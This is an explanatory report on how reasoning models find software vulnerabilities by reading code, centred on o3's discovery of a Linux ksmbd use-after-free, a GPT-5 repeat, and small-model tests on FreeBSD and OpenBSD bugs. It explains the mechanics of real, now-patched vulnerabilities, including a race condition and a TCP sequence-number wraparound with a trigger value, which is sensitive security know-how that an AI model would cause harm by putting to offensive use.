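# Reasoning Models Finding Software Vulnerabilities Without Running Code

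## Vulnerabilities, reasoning models and levels of tool access

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit. For decades people have done it by reading code, by writing programs that search code for known kinds of mistake, and by feeding software strange inputs until something breaks. Since 2025 large language models have also found serious vulnerabilities, some of them by reading source code that they could not compile, run or test. The best-known example is a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, which OpenAI's o3 model reported in 2025. Other AI systems compile the code they study and attack it while it runs. Judging what a model's reading contributed to a discovery requires knowing what else the model could do, who chose the code it saw, and who checked its answer.

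### What a vulnerability is

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen other definitions, most of which describe a weakness that somebody *could* exploit or trigger. So a flaw counts as a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it. Claiming to have found one means claiming that something would happen under the right circumstances, and there is more than one way to support that claim.

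Many vulnerabilities involve memory. In C, the language of most of the Linux kernel, a program asks for memory when it needs some and has to hand it back by calling `free`. A use-after-free is a bug in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. Here is an invented one, from a print server:

```c
struct job { char title[32]; int cancelled; };
void finish(struct job *j) {
    if (j->cancelled)
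        free(j);
}
void print_job(struct job *j) {
    send_to_printer(j);
    finish(j);
    printf("finished %s\n", j->title);
}
```

For an ordinary job nothing goes wrong. If the user has cancelled the job, `finish` releases its memory, and the last statement of `print_job` then reads the title from memory that no longer belongs to the job. Each function looks sensible on its own, but it is unclear which of them should release the job. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this bug in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists that kind of confusion among the causes. Another cause is a race condition, in which two threads of a program share a piece of memory and one releases it while the other is still using it.

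The consequences vary. Often the old title is still in memory and the program prints it correctly. If the program has since reused that memory, a stray read can leak the new contents and a stray write can corrupt them. In the worst case that MITRE describes, the reused memory holds a function pointer (the address of code that the program will call later), and an attacker who overwrites it can run code of their choice.

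Other vulnerabilities have nothing to do with memory. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the catalogue's entry on missing authorization, gives the example of a message board that checks that a visitor has logged in and then displays any private message the visitor requests by number, including other people's. The program does exactly what its author wrote and doesn't crash. The policy it violates, that people may read only their own messages, may appear nowhere in the code. CERT/CC's definition still covers the flaw because it includes violations of "implicit" policies.

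### How people looked for bugs before language models

In a manual audit, a person reads the code, forms a theory of how it might go wrong and tests that theory. This method works best for rules that the designers never wrote down. MITRE recommends it particularly for checking custom permission schemes, but warns that reviewers may not have time to read all the code.

Rule-based static analysis automates part of that reading. Experts write rules, and an analyser applies them to the source code without executing it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule as one that looks for a path from a "source", where untrusted data enters, to a "sink", where the data can do harm. A classic example is text from a web form that ends up inside a database command. Two analysers appear often in work on language models: CodeQL, which treats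 code as a database to query, and Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of the code. Both are fast, but they depend on handwritten rules, so they work best on mistakes that somebody has seen before.

Analysers also raise many false alarms. In 2025 the company Ghost Security scanned nearly 3,000 open-source projects for three common types of flaw and got 2,116 alerts, of which 180 were real, according to Help Net Security's *91% noise*. That is a precision (the share of reports that are real vulnerabilities) of under 9 percent. A check on Python web applications did worst, with six real flaws in 1,166 alerts. Language models did most of the sorting and human analysts made the final decisions, so the exact figures depend partly on the models' judgement. Analysers raise false alarms because they can recognise a risky function call without being able to tell whether an attacker controls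 its input. The study also found a money-transfer function that never checked whether the source account belonged to the user, a flaw with no risky call for a rule to match.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program. A fuzzer generates many inputs, either at random or by a more sophisticated method, feeds them to the program and watches for crashes. On its own, it could easily miss the print-server bug even after generating an input that triggers it, because the stale title usually prints without trouble. People therefore pair fuzzers with sanitizers. A sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer adds checks during compilation that stop the program and report an error when it accesses memory illegally. MITRE notes that a sanitizer still needs an input that reaches the bug, and that it reports the illegal access rather than the original mistake. In the print server, it would stop at the `printf`, while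 a programmer might well decide to fix `finish`.

According to *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which presents a language model specialised in vulnerability detection, fuzzing introduces no false positives and yields inputs that trigger the bug, but is inefficient. The claim about false positives holds for crashes. When an authorization check is missing, however, a fuzzer can open other people's messages without detecting a failure. MITRE's ratings for static analysis show a similar gap, with "high" effectiveness against use-after-free and "limited" effectiveness against missing authorization.

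### Reasoning models and what fits in front of them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token as about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's model. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, whereas an ordinary chat model begins its answer straight away.

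OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Its results improved with more of this training and, separately, with more computing time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems break a task into smaller steps and work through them one after another, though they can also produce chains of thought that are irrelevant, are repetitive or lead nowhere.

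This should help with code. To spot the print-server bug, one has to notice that a job can be cancelled, that `finish` then releases it, that `print_job` continues anyway, and that the `printf` reads the released memory. A model with room to write can set down these steps in turn and abandon a path that turns out to be harmless. Some people object to calling this "reasoning". When a reader protested that language models merely predict which characters follow which, Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, replied that he meant nothing human by the word and would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. This report uses the word in the same sense.

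A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it answers, including its chain of thought and the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's most recent models. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates this to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Heelan's largest prompt, about 12,000 lines of kernel code, came to about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would hold about 120,000 lines, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Filling the window unnecessarily is also unwise, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot.

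Some person or program therefore has to choose which code to show the model, a choice called context selection. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) claims that what a model is allowed to see mainly determines the quality of every response. Whether or not that is true of coding assistants in general, a narrower version holds for bug-finding, because a model that sees `print_job` without `finish` can only guess what `finish` does. Heelan included the code that sets up and tears down connections in his prompts because he expected the model to report false positives if it had to guess about that code.

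The harness is the program around the model. It determines what code the model sees, which tools it has, how often it is queried, and how its answers are filtered. A harness can be a few lines of script or a large system. The security company AISLE built a scanner around small models, including gpt-5.4-nano. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that this model could spot a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) that had been in an operating-system kernel for more than twenty years, but could not reliably put its answer into a standard data format. AISLE's engineers had to write extensive code just to extract the findings from the model's output, so they deserve some of the credit for any bug the scanner finds.

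### Five levels of access

The tools are the part of a harness that most directly determines whether a model is only reading code. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it plan and use tools over many steps. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) sorts security agents' tools into groups that include static analysis, dynamic analysis (fuzzers, debuggers, sandboxes), code execution and information retrieval. A scale of five levels of tool access is enough to distinguish reading code from running it.

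| Level | What the model has | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code pasted into one prompt | Tool-free, reading-only |
| 1 | The same, with a program that makes many such calls and compares the answers | Tool-free, reading-only |
| 2 | The ability to open and search files itself | Reading-only |
| 3 | A static analyser to query | No execution, but more than reading |
| 4 | Execution tools: it can compile, run, debug and fuzz the code | Can execute |

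A level describes which tools the model has, whether or not it uses them. A run in which the model has a debugger but never opens it is still a level 4 run.

Level 1 matters because asking again can change the result a lot. On the AIME, o1's score rose from 74 to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Exam answers are numbers, so a program can easily check whether two of them agree. Bug reports are harder to match, since two reports may describe one flaw in different words or two flaws in similar words. In Heelan's experiment, a script sent the same prompt to o3 a hundred times and saved the answers, and Heelan compared them. Level 1 also depends on how a program picks among the answers. For an informatics olympiad, OpenAI had a descendant of o1 write many candidate solutions to each problem and submitted 50 of them, chosen partly by how the candidates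 did on test cases. This scored 213 points, against 156 for a random choice. Running candidates on test cases is execution, so a harness that did the same with bug reports would no longer be at level 1, even if the model used no tools in any single call.

*Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026), by the company that makes the Semgrep analyser, gives real examples of the higher levels. Deepsec, from Vercel Labs, uses simple text patterns to find suspicious places in a web application, then lets a model investigate them with read-only tools. Visa's VVAH passes code through eleven stages, including one in which a second reviewer tries to refute each finding, and never executes anything. Both belong at level 2. Deepsec's text patterns are a crude form of static analysis, but they only select context before the model starts, and the model cannot query them.

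At level 3, either the analyser or the model can work first. Cisco's ai-deep-sast runs Semgrep and then has a model sort the alerts. KNighter, one of the research systems that Li and colleagues tested, has a model write new checking rules, which a conventional analyser then applies. Neither system runs the code under study, but level 3 is not reading-only because the analyser supplies facts that the model has not worked out by reading, such as that data can travel from one function to another through six others.

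The defending-code-harness is a strict example of level 4. Anthropic released it, and Semgrep now maintains its own version. Its agents write malicious inputs for C and C++ programs, and a finding counts only if the program crashes under AddressSanitizer in three out of three runs in an isolated container. Raptor, a community project, combines the model with CodeQL, Semgrep and a fuzzer.

Semgrep points out that "finding" means different things at different levels, from a static match that a model has reviewed to a reproducible crash, so the totals that different harnesses report are not directly comparable. A product's level can also vary. Cloudflare's security-audit-skill is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, which can optionally build and run the code to confirm a suspected vulnerability. It works at level 4 if the agent has permission to do this and at level 2 otherwise.

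### Discovery, context selection and confirmation

Three invented cases with the print server show how far the levels go towards settling who or what found a bug.

A model with a compiler and a command line might read the whole server, suspect that `print_job` uses cancelled jobs after they are freed, and write a small script that cancels a job halfway through. AddressSanitizer then stops the server at the `printf`. This is a level 4 run, but the discovery came from reading if the model suspected the bug before the crash. If the model had started a fuzzer first and read the code afterwards to explain the crash, the discovery would have come from fuzzing. Only a log of the run can show which came first. The log might also show nine other suspicions that the model dropped when its scripts ran without errors. In that case, the execution tools confirmed one bug and also kept nine false reports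 out of the result, so the result no longer shows how well the model would have done by reading alone.

In another office, a programmer notices that the server misbehaves when people cancel jobs. She pastes the ten lines into a chat window and asks whether they contain a memory bug, and the model correctly explains the use-after-free. The run is at level 0 because the model only reads code. But the programmer did most of the search when she picked ten lines out of the whole program and named the kind of mistake to look for. The model deserves credit for recognising the bug, but not for selecting the context.

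After Anthropic announced vulnerabilities found by its Mythos model, AISLE extracted the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to be very large to recognise this bug when given the right code. It is much weaker evidence that small models could find the bug by searching all of FreeBSD, because the test doesn't show how many alarms they would raise in the rest of the code. Heelan recognised this problem in his own test and argued that picking functions by hand is no good unless one can say how an automated system would have picked them. Where such a rule exists, the credit for selecting the context goes to the harness and whoever designed it.

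Suppose a model at level 2 goes through the server's code by itself and files forty reports. An engineer then builds the server, tests each report and gets three of them to crash it. The run is still reading-only, because the model saw none of the engineer's results. The model did the discovery and much of the context selection, since it chose which files to open, while the engineer did the confirmation and the triage, which is the sorting of real reports from the rest. It is true that the model found three bugs, but that summary leaves out thirty-seven failed attempts. If the engineer pastes a sanitizer's output into the conversation and asks the model to think again, the run counts as level 4 from that point, because the model has seen the result of an execution, even though a person supplied it.

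### Arguments and instances

A program has a vulnerability if some input, perhaps with particular timing, makes it do something its security policy forbids. One can support the claim that such an input exists by reasoning from the code or by producing the input. Reading the code yields an argument, for example that a flag can be set, so a certain branch runs and frees memory before a later line reads it. Running the program can show that a specific input triggers the violation. Security researchers call such an input, or a program that delivers it, a proof of concept.

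A model's argument that a bug exists depends partly on premises about code that nobody quoted. For example, another file in the print server might remove cancelled jobs from the queue before they reach `print_job`. Then the bug cannot occur, even though every line of the report is accurate. If the model supplies an input meant to trigger the bug, one can run the server on it instead of trusting the model's account. Heelan concluded that, given a way to verify the answers, it would not matter if 99 percent of a model's output were nonsense, because one could filter it out. He found it more useful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, a device for drawing samples.

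Running the code helps more with confirming bugs than with ruling them out, though. A crash proves that the program can crash, but a run without one proves very little, since another input or slightly different timing might have caused a crash. This problem is worst for bugs that depend on a race between two threads. The rule requiring three crashes in three runs would reject a use-after-free that causes a crash only once in a hundred tries, and a careful argument from the code may be the best available evidence for such a bug. Showing that no bad input exists also requires an argument.

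Running code can also produce an example of the wrong thing. A test program that calls `print_job` directly with a cancelled job will crash every time, even if the real server filters out such jobs beforehand. The crash demonstrates a fault in the function, but whether an attacker can reach that fault is still open to argument. For the message board, running the code shows that one user can open another's message, but somebody still has to know that the message was private. MITRE makes the same point about automated testing in general, which may find every page that lacks a permission check but leaves a person to decide which of those pages needed one.

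## How o3 found a Linux kernel bug by reading code in 2025

In the spring of 2025 Heelan was auditing ksmbd by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. ksmbd is the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using SMB, a protocol best known from Windows. It accepts requests from other machines and runs inside the kernel, so a memory bug there matters more than it would in most programs. When OpenAI released o3 in April, Heelan tested whether it could find one of the bugs he had just found. During the test, o3 reported a bug he didn't know about.

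### The bug that Heelan had found by hand

The test bug was CVE-2025-37778. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) When a client logs in to ksmbd, the server creates a session, a record that represents the login. One field of this record, `sess->user`, points to a separate block of memory that describes the user. Clients can prove who they are in several ways, one of which is a system called Kerberos, and SMB lets a client log in again on a session that already exists. Shortened and with simpler names, the code for a Kerberos login looks like this:

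```c
int krb5_authenticate(struct session *sess) {
    if (sess->state == VALID)
        free_user(sess->user);
    if (check_ticket(sess) != OK)    /* may store a new user */
        return LOGIN_FAILED;
    ...
}
```

If an earlier login succeeded, the session is valid, and `krb5_authenticate` frees the old user before it checks the new login. Heelan guesses that whoever wrote this expected either that `check_ticket` would store a new user or that the login would fail and nothing would read `sess->user` again. But `check_ticket` can return without storing a user. The function that called `krb5_authenticate` then reads the user's flags from `sess->user` while it handles the failure, after the server has freed that memory. NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* (2025), the bug's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same sequence. Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities,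 lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and affected kernels going back to version 5.15.

Finding this bug requires working out how the session can already be valid when the server reaches the free. It also requires working out which paths through `check_ticket` leave the old pointer in place, what makes the server take them, and what else might use the pointer afterwards. In a sample report from o3 that Heelan published, the session is already valid because the client has logged in successfully before sending a second login request on the same session, which SMB permits.

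Heelan thought the bug made a good benchmark because it was neither trivial nor very complicated. He could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes. The ksmbd functions between the arrival of a network packet and the bug total about 3,300 lines, and understanding them requires little knowledge of the rest of the kernel.

### What Heelan put in the prompt

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finder, so he needed a rule that a program could follow to choose the code. SMB clients send commands such as "session setup" (logging in), "write" and "logoff", and ksmbd has a handler function for each. Heelan's rule was to take one handler and all the functions it calls, directly or through other functions, to a call depth of three. He also included the code that reads a request from the network, parses it, picks the handler and tears down the connection. For session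 setup this came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

The rule is mechanical, but Heelan already knew the bug when he set the call depth. He chose three because that was the depth needed to include all the relevant code. In a search for unknown bugs, the depth would have to be guessed, and the selection would sometimes omit necessary code or include too much that is irrelevant. The experiment therefore measures how well o3 finds a bug when it has been given all the code needed to see it.

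The prompt also described ksmbd, its architecture and the kind of attacker it has to withstand. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told o3 to look for dangling pointers (pointers to memory that the program has released) that lead to a use-after-free. He asked it to trace the path from the code's entry point to the bug and work out how an attacker would get the outcome they needed from each condition along the way. He also told o3 to ask for any important function that was missing, although nobody would have supplied it because a run consisted of one question and one answer. Finally, he told it not to report hypothetical vulnerabilities and said that reporting nothing was better than reporting something false.

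Heelan had not tested whether any of this helped, and he compared writing the system prompt to saying a prayer. Without such a test, nobody can tell how often o3 reported nothing because the prompt asked for silence and how often because it missed the bug.

### A hundred answers about the Kerberos bug

o3 reported the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs, all of them tool-free. In another 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102. Heelan counts "runs" for the first two and "reports" for the last, so perhaps a couple of runs contained two false reports each, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy. On his figures, 8 of 36 reports were real, which is a precision of 22 percent. Anyone who ran o3 just once would most likely have been told, wrongly, that the code was fine.

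Two older Anthropic models did worse on the same code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. That may be right, but 8 successes against 3 is weak evidence, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about one such comparison in five. The gap between o3's 8 and Sonnet 3.5's 0 is much harder to attribute to chance.

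Sonnet 3.7 could explain the bug when it found it. A sample report Heelan published traces the free, the failed login that leaves no new user behind, and the later access to the user's flags. Heelan noticed that o3's reports were condensed and easy to follow, though sometimes too brief, while Sonnet's resembled a work log. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter KTibow suggested that Heelan had not given Sonnet a separate space to think, so it had to mix its thinking with its report. If so, the comparison may understate what Sonnet 3.7 could do.

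### The larger prompt and the logoff bug

Heelan then selected code more crudely, giving o3 all the command handlers at once instead of one at a time. The handlers sit together in a file of about 9,000 lines. With the connection code and the code that picks a handler, the prompt came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. That is half the model's context window, which holds 200,000 tokens according to OpenAI's *o3*. If o3 could still find bugs in a prompt this long, an automated system could simply give it entire files.

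Heelan again ran the prompt 100 times, and o3 reported the Kerberos bug once. The prompt still contained all the code needed to understand the bug, along with thousands of unrelated lines. Newer models have had similar trouble. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, GPT 5.4 worked out the essentials of a FreeBSD bug in only 2 of 8 attempts when given the whole file, but succeeded when given only the function.

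In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a bug he had never seen, CVE-2025-37899. It also involves freeing `sess->user`, but in the handler for the logoff command, and it needs two things to happen at the same time.

Since SMB 3.0, a client can open a second connection to the server and bind it to a session it already has. Both connections then share one session record, and so one `sess->user`. The server can process requests from the two connections at the same time, in separate threads. Programmers usually make such sharing safe with a reference count, which counts how many parts of the program are using an object so that it isn't freed too early. ksmbd keeps a reference count for the session, but not for the user object that the session points to.

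| Step | Connection 1 | Connection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client logs in, and the server creates the session and its user object | |
| 2 | | The client binds this connection to the same session |
| 3 | | The client sends a request, such as a write; a thread starts on it and raises the session's reference count |
| 4 | The client logs off; another thread waits for the requests on connection 1 to finish | The thread is still working |
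| 5 | The thread frees the user object | The thread is still working |
| 6 | | The thread follows `sess->user` into memory that the server has released |
| 7 | The thread sets `sess->user` to NULL, the value that means "points to nothing" | |

The last two steps can happen in either order. If the thread on connection 2 reads the pointer after step 7, it gets NULL and tries to use it as an address. This is a different bug, which can crash the server without touching the released memory. o3's report distinguished the two cases.

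The bug is easy to miss because the logoff handler contains code that looks like protection. The handler waits for running requests to finish before it frees anything, but only for those on its own connection, and the dangerous request is on the other connection. It also holds a lock while it marks the session as expired, but releases it before the free. o3 identified both the limited wait and the lack of synchronised access to the user object.

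In the Kerberos bug, a single thread frees the user object and then reads it, so a reader can find the mistake by following one path through the code. Finding the logoff bug requires considering two threads running different functions and noticing that nothing stops one from freeing the object while the other is still using it. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a vulnerability of this kind.

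NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) gives a slightly different example from o3's. In NVD's example, the second connection is still binding to the session when the logoff frees the user, and the session setup code keeps using the pointer. The underlying mistake is the same. Heelan's fix was very short. The version that Nazar Kalashnikov later adapted for kernel 6.6 only deletes the four lines that free the user at logoff.

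### Why setting the pointer to NULL was not enough

The logoff report also exposed a mistake by Heelan. In mid-April he had fixed the Kerberos bug by setting `sess->user` to NULL immediately after the free. This works for the sequence of events he had in mind, because the code that handles a failed login reads the flags only if `sess->user` is not NULL.

But the logoff handler was vulnerable even though it already set the pointer to NULL after freeing the user. Between the free and the assignment, `sess->user` briefly still points to released memory, and a thread serving another connection can use the pointer. The same thing could happen during a Kerberos login. Heelan knew that two connections could share a session, and had relied on this for an earlier ksmbd vulnerability, but he hadn't thought of it when he wrote the repair.

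He went back to the reports that o3 had written about the Kerberos bug in the smaller experiment. Some contained the same mistake he had made, but others included the correct point that setting the pointer to NULL would not be enough because of session binding. o3 had written those reports before he realised his mistake.

The kernel's records confirm this, as the remaining gap received its own CVE number. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail*, even after the first repair, another thread could still use the pointer between the free and the assignment. In a second patch, Heelan removed the free from `krb5_authenticate`. When a client logs in again, the server now compares the new user with the session's existing user and refuses the login if they differ. If they match, it discards the new copy and keeps the old one, so any other thread using the old object can continue safely. Heelan's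 logoff patch came directly on top of this one and also leaves the shared object alone.

Heelan concluded that he would have done a better job on the original bug with o3 than without it, but only "in theory". With so many false reports, he wasn't sure he would have read each one carefully enough to notice the better solution. His doubt seems justified, since by his own account he noticed it only after he had learned from the logoff report what to look for.

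### What came from Heelan and what came from o3

Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 without explaining how he counted. The figure can't come from the smaller experiment, which produced 3.5 false reports for each real one. It would fit the larger experiment if he was counting answers, since o3 reported each of the two bugs once in 100 runs, which makes two useful answers. But o3 may have reported no bug in some of the other 98 runs, and those answers take no time to discard. If he meant fifty false reports for every real one, someone would have had to read about a hundred plausible accounts of bugs that didn't exist. He published no breakdown of the larger experiment that would show which he meant.

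On either reading, somebody had to recognise the right report. In the Hacker News discussion, the commenter Retr0id noted that Heelan was well placed to do this because he knew the code thoroughly. He had spent weeks or more working in the same module, understood session binding, and had just fixed a bug involving the same pointer. A developer without that background might have dismissed the logoff report with the rest, or taken a day to decide.

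Heelan's contribution started well before that, when he chose ksmbd and told o3 to look for one class of bug. Naming the class probably helped o3 concentrate, but it left other classes out of the search. ksmbd has had those too. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* reports that a team of AI agents later found two places where the server could write past the end of a reply buffer. Heelan also decided which code o3 would see and, as described above, he chose the code for the Kerberos test with the known bug in mind.

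None of that applies in the same way to the logoff bug, because Heelan didn't know it existed and couldn't have shaped the prompt around it. The logoff handler was in the prompt because he included all the handlers. A reader of his post named Ryan objected that it was unsurprising for o3 to find a close relative of the benchmark bug, and that strictly speaking Heelan had made the discovery himself while reviewing the model's failures. The two bugs are similar, partly because the prompt asked for use-after-free bugs in code that frees the same object in several places. But the prompt didn't mention `sess->user` as a suspect, as far as one can tell from Heelan's description, and it certainly didn't explain what was wrong with the logoff handler.

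The second half of Ryan's objection seems to me to get the credit the wrong way round.

The report identified the function, the two connections, the missing reference count and the order of events. Heelan needed expertise to recognise that it was correct, but he didn't have to supply any missing steps.

Only human review confirmed the logoff bug. Heelan checked o3's argument against the code, and Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd, approved the patch. Heelan's account mentions no crash or proof of concept for this bug. Human review is respectable evidence for a bug that depends on timing, and o3's argument is short enough for anyone who reads C to follow.

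### Whether one hit in a hundred is luck

Some commenters on the programming forum Lobsters were unimpressed by the success rates in Heelan's article. One, grayhatter, thought "find" was a very loose word for 8 percent, and looser still for 1 percent. Another, river, compared the benchmark to asking a model a hard question whose answer you already know and adjusting the prompt until it agrees with you.

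river's complaint has some force against the Kerberos result, given how Heelan chose the call depth. It has none against the logoff bug, because there was no known answer to steer towards.

o3's success rate was low, but its correct report was more than a blind guess. It depended on several claims about the code: that two connections can share a session, that the reference count doesn't cover the user object, and that the logoff handler waits for only one of the connections. If any of them had been false, the argument would have failed. Twelve thousand lines of C allow an enormous number of wrong explanations, so a model is very unlikely to find the right one without tracking what the code does.

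The model could not have remembered the answer either, because OpenAI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as 1 June 2024, more than ten months before Heelan's first Kerberos patch. The model may well have seen older ksmbd bugs in training, including some involving session binding, and that could have helped, though Heelan had the same advantage.

Luck can also mean that a repeat might have failed, and in that sense the sceptics are right. A single hit in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from a small fraction of 1 percent to about 5 percent. Even at exactly 1 percent, more than a third of such experiments would find nothing. People who tried something similar on other code in 2025 and found nothing also had much less reason to write about it, so one published success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

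How much a low success rate matters depends on how much money and work go into the failed runs. At OpenAI's current list price for o3, the input for all 100 of the larger runs would cost about $20, plus the cost of the output. Almost anyone who cares about the security of a kernel module could afford that. Reading the results is the harder part, and the work grows with every additional run. The Hacker News commenter moyix proposed automating it by letting an agent send inputs to an unmodified ksmbd until the kernel's own sanitizer reported an error, although this would require running the code.

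### A repeat with GPT-5

In *slice* (August 2025), a developer known as noperator described a tool that finds the Kerberos bug far more reliably, still without compiling the code. noperator wanted to solve two problems Heelan had left open: how a program should choose which code to examine, and how to limit false reports.

Slice started from all of ksmbd, which is 58 files and 26,400 lines. This is about 204,000 tokens, too many to fit into o3's context window. CodeQL, which had recently gained the ability to analyse C without building it, did the first search. Its standard queries for use-after-free bugs found nothing useful, so noperator wrote a much more permissive one, which returned 1,722 pairs of a free and a possible later use. A second program fetched the source code for each pair and discarded those not connected by a chain of at most three function calls, which left 217 pairs.

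The first language model in the procedure, the small and cheap GPT-5 mini, checked whether the use in each of the 217 pairs could follow the free and whether both involved the same object. About nine pairs passed. The full GPT-5 then examined those in depth for conditions that would lead the program to use the released memory, and typically one remained. noperator ran the whole procedure ten times, at an average cost of $3.35 per run, and found the Kerberos bug every time. One run also produced a second report, about a different part of ksmbd, that noperator had not yet checked.

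GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 and o3 scored 8 out of 100, but GPT-5 had a much easier task. o3 had to search 27,000 tokens of code for a bug that might not be there. GPT-5 received about 3,400 tokens per candidate, and CodeQL had already marked the free and the use. Because CodeQL did part of the search, Slice is a level 3 system. noperator also knew which bug the query needed to catch, and loosened the query until it caught it. The newer model and the better harness both contributed to the improvement, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

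Slice did not report the logoff bug in any of the ten runs, although the bug was present. The copy of ksmbd that noperator scanned still lacked Heelan's first Kerberos repair, so it must also have lacked the later logoff repair. The most likely explanation is how Slice narrows its candidates. It looks for a free and a use connected by a chain of function calls, but in the logoff bug the two happen in separate threads, with no call leading from one to the other. The filter can let some races through, since the unchecked extra report described one. But the step that made Slice so reliable on the Kerberos bug probably removed the logoff bug before GPT-5 could read it, whereas o3 was given 12,000 unsorted lines that included the code for both threads.

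## What models find by reading isolated functions and whole codebases

Recognising a bug in code that something else has already singled out, as GPT-5 did in Slice, is a different task from finding one among thousands of unrelated lines, as o3 did with the logoff bug. In April 2026, the security companies AISLE and Semgrep tested models on the same two bugs. Their conclusions seem to conflict, largely because AISLE tested only recognition, while Semgrep also tested search.

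### One FreeBSD function and eight small models

AISLE tested its eight small models on two of the bugs Mythos had found, one each in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Each model got a single call and no tools, so these were level 0 runs.

The FreeBSD bug, CVE-2026-4747, is in code that checks the credentials of clients of NFS, a file-sharing protocol. The function copies a credential from the client's packet into a 128-byte buffer, where a header already takes up 32 bytes. That leaves 96 bytes, but the server accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end. To find the bug, a reader has to subtract 32 from 128 and notice that the code never compares the result with the credential length given in the packet. All eight models also worked out roughly how much room the buffer had left.

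They did much worse on the OpenBSD bug, which is also in a single function.

### Why signed wraparound is harder to see

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends. With an option called SACK, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, so the sender repeats only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, or "holes". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kernel updates this list when a new report arrives. The kernel deletes any hole that the reported range fills, and adds a new hole at the end of the list if the range starts beyond everything acknowledged so far. If one report deletes the only hole and also adds a new one, the kernel writes through a pointer that is now NULL, and the machine crashes.

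This looks impossible, because the range can delete the hole only if it starts at or before the hole's beginning, and can add a new one only if it starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the existing hole.

But TCP's numbers have only 32 bits and wrap around to zero. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result, read as a signed integer, is negative. This works while the two are less than halfway around from each other. On a clock, eight is five hours before one and also five hours after three. So if the hole starts at one and the highest acknowledged byte is at three, a range that starts at eight passes both tests. In TCP, if the hole starts at 1,000 and the highest acknowledged byte is 2,000, a range starting at 2,147,485,148 counts as both before the hole and after the acknowledged byte,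 because both subtractions give −2,147,483,148. An attacker can send such a range because the kernel checks where it ends but not where it starts.

A reader therefore has to combine three facts, none of which looks dangerous alone. The missing check is harmless with ordinary numbers, the write through a NULL pointer seems unreachable, and the comparison fails only for numbers that a legitimate sender would not use. Someone who notices the first two and misses the third will reasonably conclude that the code is safe. DeepSeek R1 traced the NULL pointer but dismissed wraparound, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

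AISLE graded the answers from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, recovered the whole chain, and its proposed fix was essentially the one OpenBSD made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. In an earlier experiment, Kimi wrote a step-by-step attack with specific sequence numbers after two follow-up prompts, though nobody ran it.

### The repaired FreeBSD function

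After AISLE published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE called this a fair test and repeated it with most of its models, generally three times each.

| Model | Patched FreeBSD function judged safe | Grade on the OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
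| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

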